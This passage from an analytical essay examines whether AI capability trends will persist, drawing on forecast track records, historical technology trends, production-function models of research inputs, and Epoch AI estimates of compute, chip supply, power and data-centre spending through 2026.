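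Garfinkel, Lohn and Musser also expected capability growth to slow as a result, though Lohn and Musser stressed that progress would not halt. All three thought better algorithms had contributed too little to make up the difference. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match the 2012 image-recognition model AlexNet had fallen only 25-fold. Yet the time horizon kept doubling about every seven months, and then faster. The sceptics' prediction failed, but this is also a slight problem for the argument from several inputs. If capability kept its pace while growth in training compute fell by more than half, the two are less closely linked than the argument's fourth premise suggests.

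The next wave of predictions came in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within a few days of each other that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. TIME quoted Marcus as saying that the field had finally "hit a wall". The reasons given were that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations, that fresh training data was scarce, and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an advocate of scaling, now believed the gains from larger models had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "there is no wall". Sevilla of Epoch AI thought it was too early to tell. GPT-4 had been out for 19 months, which was still less than the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a model trained with roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-3.

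Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, writing that December, found very little new information behind the change of mood. Developers had already used most of the readily available data for GPT-4-class models, so everyone knew that further scaling would need new ideas, and nobody had shown that such ideas had been tried and failed. They also distrusted the people making claims on both sides. Sutskever, for example, had praised scaling while OpenAI was raising money for it, then turned against it when he ran a start-up with far less money. They expected rapid but uneven gains from inference scaling, in which a model does more computation before it answers.

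That forecast has held up best. The leading time horizon rose about sixtyfold between December 2024 and November 2026. The newspaper reports may have been right about the narrower question of making models bigger. In all three AI cases, the sceptics had found a real limit on the main driver of progress at the time, but progress then came from something else. We would expect this if the inputs can substitute for one another.

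But the three cases come from one boom, so they are not independent tests. Any long trend also accumulates failed predictions of its end, even if it is about to stop. If a trend runs for 20 years and then stops, someone who predicts its end every year will be wrong 19 times and right once.

### How forecasts of AI have scored

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December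 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd attributes his early errors to uncertainty about whether the faster trend of 2024 would last. He often hedged by placing his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This was sensible, because the same forecasts would have been too high if progress had returned to its old pace. His results therefore show that people underestimated an acceleration. They are weaker evidence that people underestimate AI in general, although the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast erred in the same direction. She projected compute and algorithmic efficiency forward and estimated that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's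 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges to be about twenty years too late.

The best-known forecast to overestimate progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as it had described. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Most people considered the forecast extreme, but it was off by less than many cautious ones.

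### Trends that did end

Trends that stopped are just as easy to list, and Alexander gives the first example himself. The airspeed record rose for decades as jets replaced propellers and new engines replaced the early jets, but it has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Engineers could have built faster aircraft, but no government or company wanted one enough to pay for it.

Nails are a longer-running case. In *The Price of Nails since 1695*, the economist Daniel Sichel finds that their price, relative to consumer prices in general, fell about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century, mainly because factories became more productive. Manufacturers changed methods several times during the decline. According to Conversable Economist (2022), they had moved from iron to steel by the 1880s, and at about that time began to cut nails from coils of wire,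 which made them much lighter and cheaper to ship. The decline ended around the 1930s and prices later rose. NBER's *Tracking the Price of Nails since 1695* attributes the rise partly to more expensive materials and partly to American producers' shift to specialty nails after imports had taken the cheap end of the market. The cost of an installed nail rose much less, because nail guns made installation cheaper. By then, nails had fallen from 0.4 per cent of the US economy in 1810 to a trivial share, so there was little left to gain from making them cheaper.

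Bricks are a harder case for an argument from inputs to results. The engineer and writer Brian Potter notes, in Marginal Revolution's *Brian Potter on what he has learned writing Construction Physics* (2025), that bricks have not become cheaper since the mid-nineteenth century despite huge improvements in brickmaking technology.

Processor speed is the closest parallel to the AI trends. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Over the next 20 years, the fastest desktop chips reached only a little more than 6 gigahertz. Engineers had controlled heat by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, and when they could lower it no further, faster chips would have overheated. In 2004, Lindy's law would have given the 26-year trend only a 7 per cent chance of ending within two years.

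But raising clock speed was only one way to get more computation. Manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which happens to suit neural networks. Lohn and Musser think the parallel computing behind the AI boom was largely a by-product of fears that ordinary chips would stagnate. So whether the trend of 2004 ended depends on whether one measures processor speed or the computing power one could buy.

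### Successive sigmoids

Aircraft, nails and computing all advanced through a series of technologies, each of which improved quickly, approached its limit and gave way to the next. Suppose each generation improves performance tenfold in five years and then stops. Three generations in a row produce a thousandfold gain in 15 years, an average of 58 per cent a year, and on a logarithmic scale the record looks roughly like a straight line. If the fourth generation comes five years late, performance stands still until it arrives, and the average over the 20 years falls to 41 per cent.

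The main objection to extrapolating a trend made of sigmoids is that the first three curves don't show when the fourth will begin. For the airspeed record and the price of nails, the next curve never came. AI research has also had long waits. Funding and interest collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, although chess programs kept improving through both slumps.

One reply is that the timing is only partly luck. Companies have the strongest motive to look for a new method when an established one stops producing gains, and AI companies now have far more money and researchers for that search than they had in the 1980s. The field has already made several such changes. Lohn and Musser describe how the largest models of the 2010s moved from recognising images to playing games and then to producing language. Training models to reason came after that. Money doesn't guarantee a discovery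 by a given date, but a long gap is less likely when many well-funded teams are searching at once.

### How often trends persist

Alexander picked his examples because the forecasts failed. He calls the list a hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids, but one could just as well make a similar list of broken exponentials. To find out which outcome is more common, we need a sample of trends chosen without regard to how they ended.

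Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, come closest. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each one they repeatedly picked a past date, estimated the trend from the latest six years of data available at that date, and forecast the years that followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless.

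This is fairly encouraging for two-year extrapolations, but the sample favours trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each technology's whole record, so one that improved early and then stalled could have been among the 13 they dropped. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals. The fastest to improve, DNA sequencing, became cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while effective compute in AI grows about twelvefold a year. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically.

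Their formula can be used to estimate how often a two-year stretch brings less than half the usual progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance is about 12 per cent with their figures for transistors and about 35 per cent with those for solar panels, whose price fell more slowly and less evenly. These stretches are not lasting stalls, because in the model the old rate of progress resumes afterwards. Their frequency means that two slow years for AI would be unremarkable even if the underlying trend were intact.

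A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares this method with Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to the date. The two methods made errors of similar size and usually in the same direction, so knowing how much had been produced helped little. Forecasters of AI progress can use much more than a single production figure, since they can estimate compute, data, algorithms and research labour separately and ask how they combine.

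## How several inputs combine into one rate of progress

A forecaster who knows how fast each input is growing still needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to multiply the inputs, in which case a stall in one slows progress only by that input's share of the growth. Under other rules, a single stalled input can eventually limit how much all the others contribute.

### When inputs multiply

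Effective compute follows the simple rule, since it is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. When two quantities multiply, their logarithms add:

log growth of effective compute = log growth of training compute + log growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 56 per cent of that growth and efficiency 44 per cent. If compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still triple every year, but its doubling time would lengthen from 3.3 months to 7.6. If compute growth only slowed to twofold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, or 72 per cent of the original logarithmic rate.

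The same method can divide compute into its parts. By 80,000 Hours' figures, rising spending accounts for about 36 per cent of the growth in effective compute and faster chips for about 10 per cent, so freezing budgets would slow that growth far more than pausing chip design.

The argument names four inputs, but the usual formula has only two factors, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Data and research labour don't appear in it separately. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that analysts usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as a residual, the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. They therefore tend to count gains from better training data as gains in algorithmic efficiency, and researchers affect the total through the efficiency gains they produce.

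### When the factors flatten one after another

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of k sigmoids that reach their inflection points at regular intervals:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the same S-shaped function as in their fitted curves, and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between one inflection point and the next. The theorem sets upper and lower bounds on f in three periods:

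- Before time zero, f stays within a factor of five of a constant times e^(kx), which is exponential growth at rate k.
- From time zero to the last inflection point at kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After kα, f lies between a quarter and its ceiling of 1.

Growth rates make the meaning plainer. Each factor starts with a growth rate of 1 and has a ceiling of 1, so by the formula for logistic growth it grows at 1 minus its current value. Multiplying the factors adds their growth rates, which gives the product a rate of

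k − (sum of the factors' current values)

At first every value is close to 0 and the rate is k. As a factor passes through its inflection point, its value rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which lowers the rate by about 1. The table shows the rate for four factors, measured midway between inflection points. The last column gives the matching doubling times for a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

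| Factors past their inflection point | Logarithmic growth rate | Growth per unit of time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 55-fold | 4 months |
| 1 | 3 | 20-fold | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4-fold | 8 months |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7-fold | 16 months |
| 4 | 0 | none | never doubles |

The claim that all the inputs must stall together is therefore true only of a ceiling. The product stops growing only after its last factor does, but it starts to slow when the first factor flattens, and it has lost three quarters of its growth rate by the time the third does. In the formula Ge and colleagues use, the growth rate declines steadily from k to zero during the middle period, which they recognise when they write that the base of the exponent shrinks. Their statement that "progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point" is therefore too strong. Noisy measurements could hide the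 loss of one factor out of four for some time, but hardly the loss of three.

In the theorem, all the factors grow at full speed from the start and flatten at different times, and no new factors replace them. For exponential growth to continue unbroken, new factors would have to appear or the remaining ones would have to grow faster. The two-component model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data does include a new factor, a reasoning term that stays close to 1 until reasoning begins to matter and then rises. The theorem omits such terms for simplicity. A regular supply of new factors, the breakthroughs that Ge and colleagues consider necessary, could keep the growth rate constant for as long as the supply lasted. But growth in the largest training runs slowed from elevenfold a year to about fourfold without slowing the growth of the time horizon, and faster growth in other existing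 factors could explain that just as well as a new factor could.

All of this assumes that the factors multiply and that each can grow without the others. Ge and colleagues justify multiplying them by arguing that reasoning is useless without a strong base model and greatly improves one, but they say this assumption still needs substantial work to validate.

### When one input limits another

Algorithms may need growing compute to improve. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives two possible reasons: some methods work only at large scale, and testing new methods takes a lot of compute. It also notes that better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about equally to progress in several fields, including chess engines. That would be an odd coincidence if algorithms advanced through theoretical insight alone. If compute drives part of the gain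 in efficiency, the 44 per cent figure above is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. Suppose training compute stops growing when T is nine times A. Efficiency can triple for two more years, and capability rises ninefold. After that, better algorithms add nothing until there is more compute to run them on. The formula exaggerates a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues consider well established, namely that algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs more than small ones. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute, and with a fixed supply they might look for methods that suit small ones.

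Economists describe such relations with production functions, formulas that turn quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In AI research the output is research progress, and two of the main inputs are research labour and experiment compute. The Cobb-Douglas function is

output = compute^a × labour^(1 − a)

If a, the exponent on researchers, is one half, a laboratory that hires a hundred times as many researchers but buys no more compute gets ten times the output. Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but output can keep growing without limit. The growth rate of output is still the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a function of this kind for technological research in general and gives labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research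 and development. Inferring exponents from spending assumes that organisations keep their costs as low as they can, which means buying more of each input until the last dollar spent on any of them brings the same benefit.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is more general:

output = [a·compute^ρ + (1 − a)·labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When the elasticity and a are both one half, the formula reduces to 2 × compute × labour ÷ (compute + labour). With compute fixed at 1, raising labour from 1 to 10 then raises output from 1 to 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2. The table gives the output for other elasticities, again with compute fixed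 and equal weights.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

These limits apply to the pace of research, so a laboratory that has reached one still makes discoveries. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that a CES function covers only a single period. A full model must also include the effect of past discoveries on later research. Past discoveries can make later ones harder to find, so that a constant research effort brings smaller percentage gains each year, but they can also reduce the resources each experiment needs.

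Training a single model raises the same issue. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that computer scientists' scaling-law formulas implicitly treat the main inputs to training as complements. If so, a shortage of data would reduce the benefit of more compute, as Hartmann argued.

### The evidence on compute and research labour

Most of the work on this elasticity is about whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously on a fixed stock of chips. The elasticity also determines how well growing research labour could make up for a stall in compute.

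Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what AI companies buy. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only about 40 per cent more, the elasticity is one half. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

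They did this in two ways. One counts research compute in raw operations. The other counts how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to the leading ones, since a discovery made on a tiny model may not carry over to a large one. The table shows their estimates for the whole sample and for several variations.

| Sample or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
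|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero means the inputs are perfect complements. The two columns differ because they use different prices for compute, which lead to opposite interpretations of the same behaviour. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of an operation was falling, so by that measure they were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. But leading models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising. By that measure, companies were spending a larger share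 on compute as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They consider the data for raw compute better, but point out that if the raw compute version were right, adjusting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the answer. They describe their variations as qualitatively similar, though the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements. Neither estimate clearly differs from 1, since the standard error is 0.10 for the 0.89 and 0.67 for the 1.49.

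Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The worst gap is in research compute. They had one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the right-hand column depends entirely on how headcount changed. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the years.

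Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

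Without good data from AI companies, others have used estimates from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI researchers cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, calculates that this would cap AI software progress at about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers worked on it. Economists' estimates for other sectors imply caps between 2 and 100 times the present pace. The note argues that the elasticity for AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the cap at 32 times or more.

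One of its reasons is that the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two in the manufacturing studies, and nobody has tested the formula on thousandfold changes. Production also becomes more flexible over time, as firms find new ways to use whatever is plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast.

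The note's best evidence is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and according to Forethought it has not. This counts against the near-zero estimates in Whitfill and Wu's right-hand column. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

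Forethought's preferred range is less firmly grounded than its criticism of other estimates. The range rests largely on a judgement that a cap below 10 is implausible and a cap below 30 is somewhat implausible, informed by conversations with AI researchers. The caps also depend on the weight a, which the note sets at one half and treats as less important. At the manufacturing elasticity, giving compute a weight of 0.8 lowers the cap from about 6 to 1.7, and a weight of 0.2 raises it to 56.

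More recent work has not narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. In the paper's own model, the complementary inputs are research tasks, some of which only humans can do. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, however fast, the remaining tenth would limit research to about 370 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. With an elasticity of zero, the limit would be ten times. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show how far compute would hold research back.

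### What a stall would cost by the end of 2028

The disagreement about elasticity matters less over two years than over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research staff and experiment compute have both recently grown roughly threefold a year. The table shows what happens if all compute, for both training and experiments, stops growing while research labour keeps tripling each year. It assumes that research labour and experiment compute start with equal weight, and that efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles, which is close to the central estimates of both Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli.

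| Elasticity | Efficiency gain in two years | Two-year log growth of effective compute, as a share of trend | Efficiency gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 23% | 6.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 29% | 11-fold |
| 1 | 5.0-fold | 32% | 30-fold |
| 2 | 5.5-fold | 34% | 77-fold |
| Research unaffected by the freeze | 9-fold | 44% | 243-fold |

The elasticity changes the efficiency gain by less than a factor of two after two years, but by a factor of twelve after five. At first, the loss depends mainly on compute's weight in research, and the difficulty of replacing compute has a noticeable effect only as the imbalance grows. The calculation is too pessimistic if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and too optimistic if Josephson is right that the most valuable improvements need the largest experiments. A total freeze is also more severe than most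 forecasts of a stall.

If research labour freezes instead and compute keeps growing, the efficiency gains are the same as when compute freezes, because labour and compute have equal weight in research. But training compute multiplies by 16 over the two years, and effective compute grows 79 to 90 per cent as much as usual on a logarithmic scale. A stall in compute would slow progress by far the most, because compute counts in both training and research, though effective compute would still roughly double each year.

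## Computing power

The argument from several inputs depends heavily on how long compute can keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from sources that will soon run out, such as longer training runs. Most of the rest comes from rising spending, and AI investment already takes almost 1 per cent of world output.

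### Training runs and the world's stock of chips

Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six for the fivefold figure. Recent years are the hardest to check, because companies say little about how they train their best models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the fivefold trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷. 80,000 Hours reports that growth in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has slowed somewhat because developers found more effective uses for their compute.

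The total stock of AI chips is easier to estimate, since chip companies report their sales. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and roughly 16 million were in operation. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

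Training runs can keep growing faster than the stock of chips only while each new run lasts longer or uses a larger share of the world's chips.

### Which parts of the growth can last

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the measured rate. Some of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold annual growth in spending on larger clusters of chips.

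| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on larger clusters | 2.5× | 55% | Limits on budgets or supply |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 24% | Physical limits, perhaps ten years away |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 20% | A useful maximum of about nine months |

Lengthening training runs can add compute only up to a point, because if a run goes on too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that the trend towards longer runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training has settled at about two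 months. Without longer runs, the other two sources would still multiply training compute by 3.7 a year.

Chip performance per dollar can grow for longer, but it improves in jumps. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis in which hardware could improve at least another fiftyfold, enough for about ten years of growth at the recent rate.

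The switch to reinforcement learning brought another one-time gain. In 2024, reinforcement learning used only a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than total training compute. 80,000 Hours says it now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 38 per cent of the chips then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20 per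 cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Beyond that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Within a company, training competes for computing power with inference, the computing needed to answer users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Even if it had stopped serving customers, it could only have doubled its research compute, and it could not have repeated that gain. A single training run can already take up much of a company's compute. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months at a time when the company had about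 500,000 chips.

*AI in 2030* argues that inference won't crowd out training either. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training. Evidence so far suggests that a model trained with ten times the compute can do the same work with about a tenth of the inference compute. The company could then use 10 units for each and produce the same output with 20 units instead of 101. Because a very uneven split is wasteful, training compute should grow roughly in line with the company's total compute.

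### Chips, communication, power and sites

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to it, and specialised packaging that connects the two. A shortage of any of these limits the number of finished chips, so shipments reflect the supply of whichever is scarcest. Shipments have been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the processors it makes with Google. That was 65 per cent more than in the second quarter, with twice the total computing power. But demand has grown faster than supply. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), data-centre operators and chip makers are having to sign very expensive long-term contracts to secure memory.

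Communication between chips also limits very large training runs. Each chip processes part of a batch of data, and the chips must then exchange results before starting the next batch. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond some size these add little, and the exchanges don't get any faster. For example, a hypothetical 60-day run that needs five seconds per batch has time for about a million batches, whether it uses 100,000 chips or 10 million. Lohn and Musser already saw traffic between chips as a bottleneck in 2022, yet Grok 4 later used more than 20 times the compute of GPT-4. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because much of its compute goes into generating practice solutions, which separate data centres can produce with little communication.

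Developers will probably need to train across several sites to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Jaeho Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run will by then need 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take that whole site five and a half months. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre.

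Using several sites also makes it easier to get enough electricity, since no single local grid has to supply a whole training run. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use. A developer who can't get a large enough grid connection can generate power on site from gas, or from solar panels with batteries. This has let construction continue so far, although the equipment takes time to obtain and install.

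Construction time is a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so one due to open by the end of 2028 has to be under way by about now. Microsoft has already lowered its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), said that demand still exceeded supply.

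Local opposition to data centres mostly causes the same delays. If a council refuses permission, the developer can go elsewhere but has to start again with land, permits and a grid connection. Losing six months adds about a quarter to a two-year project. A few refusals would hardly change the world's total computing power, but if many places refused at once, the sites due to open in 2028 and 2029 would be affected most, because builders have already started work on most of the sites due sooner.

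### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, is the most detailed case that compute can keep growing for the rest of the decade. It takes the existing trend as the default and looks for reasons it might end. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued, the largest models of 2030 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to train one.

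Epoch AI projects that the cluster for such a model would cost about $200 billion. Developing one model would cost only billions, because the chips would be used for years and for other work too. The largest training runs then drew a little over 100 megawatts. Their power use had been growing 2.1-fold a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power plant generates. AI as a whole would use 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity, or 2.4 per cent if its consumption doubled every year.

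Epoch AI examined investment, data, power, chip production and communication delays, and found no clear obstacle before 2030 in any of them. It was least sure about investment. Companies' spending plans supported the trend until 2028, but after that investors would have to see enough promise in AI to keep paying. It named three kinds of event that could break the trend:

- a change in society's attitude, such as a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation
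- a shortage of chips or energy
- a change in how companies develop AI, such as the automation of much of the research, which could speed progress up

It also acknowledged that training runs larger than a few gigawatts might be too hard to organise by 2030. If capabilities stalled, companies might use their clusters to serve existing models instead of training new ones.

The table compares the growth rates and power use in *AI in 2030* with Epoch AI's later estimates.

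| Quantity | *AI in 2030* | Estimates published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 4–5× a year | 5× a year, with little data on recent models |
| World stock of AI compute | 2.3× a year | 3× in 2025 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 2.5× a year | 3.5× a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.49× a year |
| Power used by all AI in 2026 | 5–10 gigawatts (implied) | tens of gigawatts |

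For the last row, *AI in 2030* gives no figure for 2026, but counting back from its 2030 projections gives about 5 gigawatts, and doubling its 2023 estimate each year gives 9. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the actual figure in the tens of gigawatts, so the projection was too low by at least a factor of two.

The build-out has run ahead of a forecast that many readers would have thought aggressive, and power has not limited it so far. If the largest sites reach a gigawatt in 2026, power for the largest training runs would have to grow by less than 1.8-fold a year to reach 10 gigawatts in 2030. But costs have also grown faster than expected, which brings the limit on spending closer. Outsiders also can't yet check the projection that matters most for capability, the size of the largest training run.

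### Money spent and money promised

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest data-centre operators at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion at the start of the year. The four spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year before. Not all of this spending goes to AI. Executives have said spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

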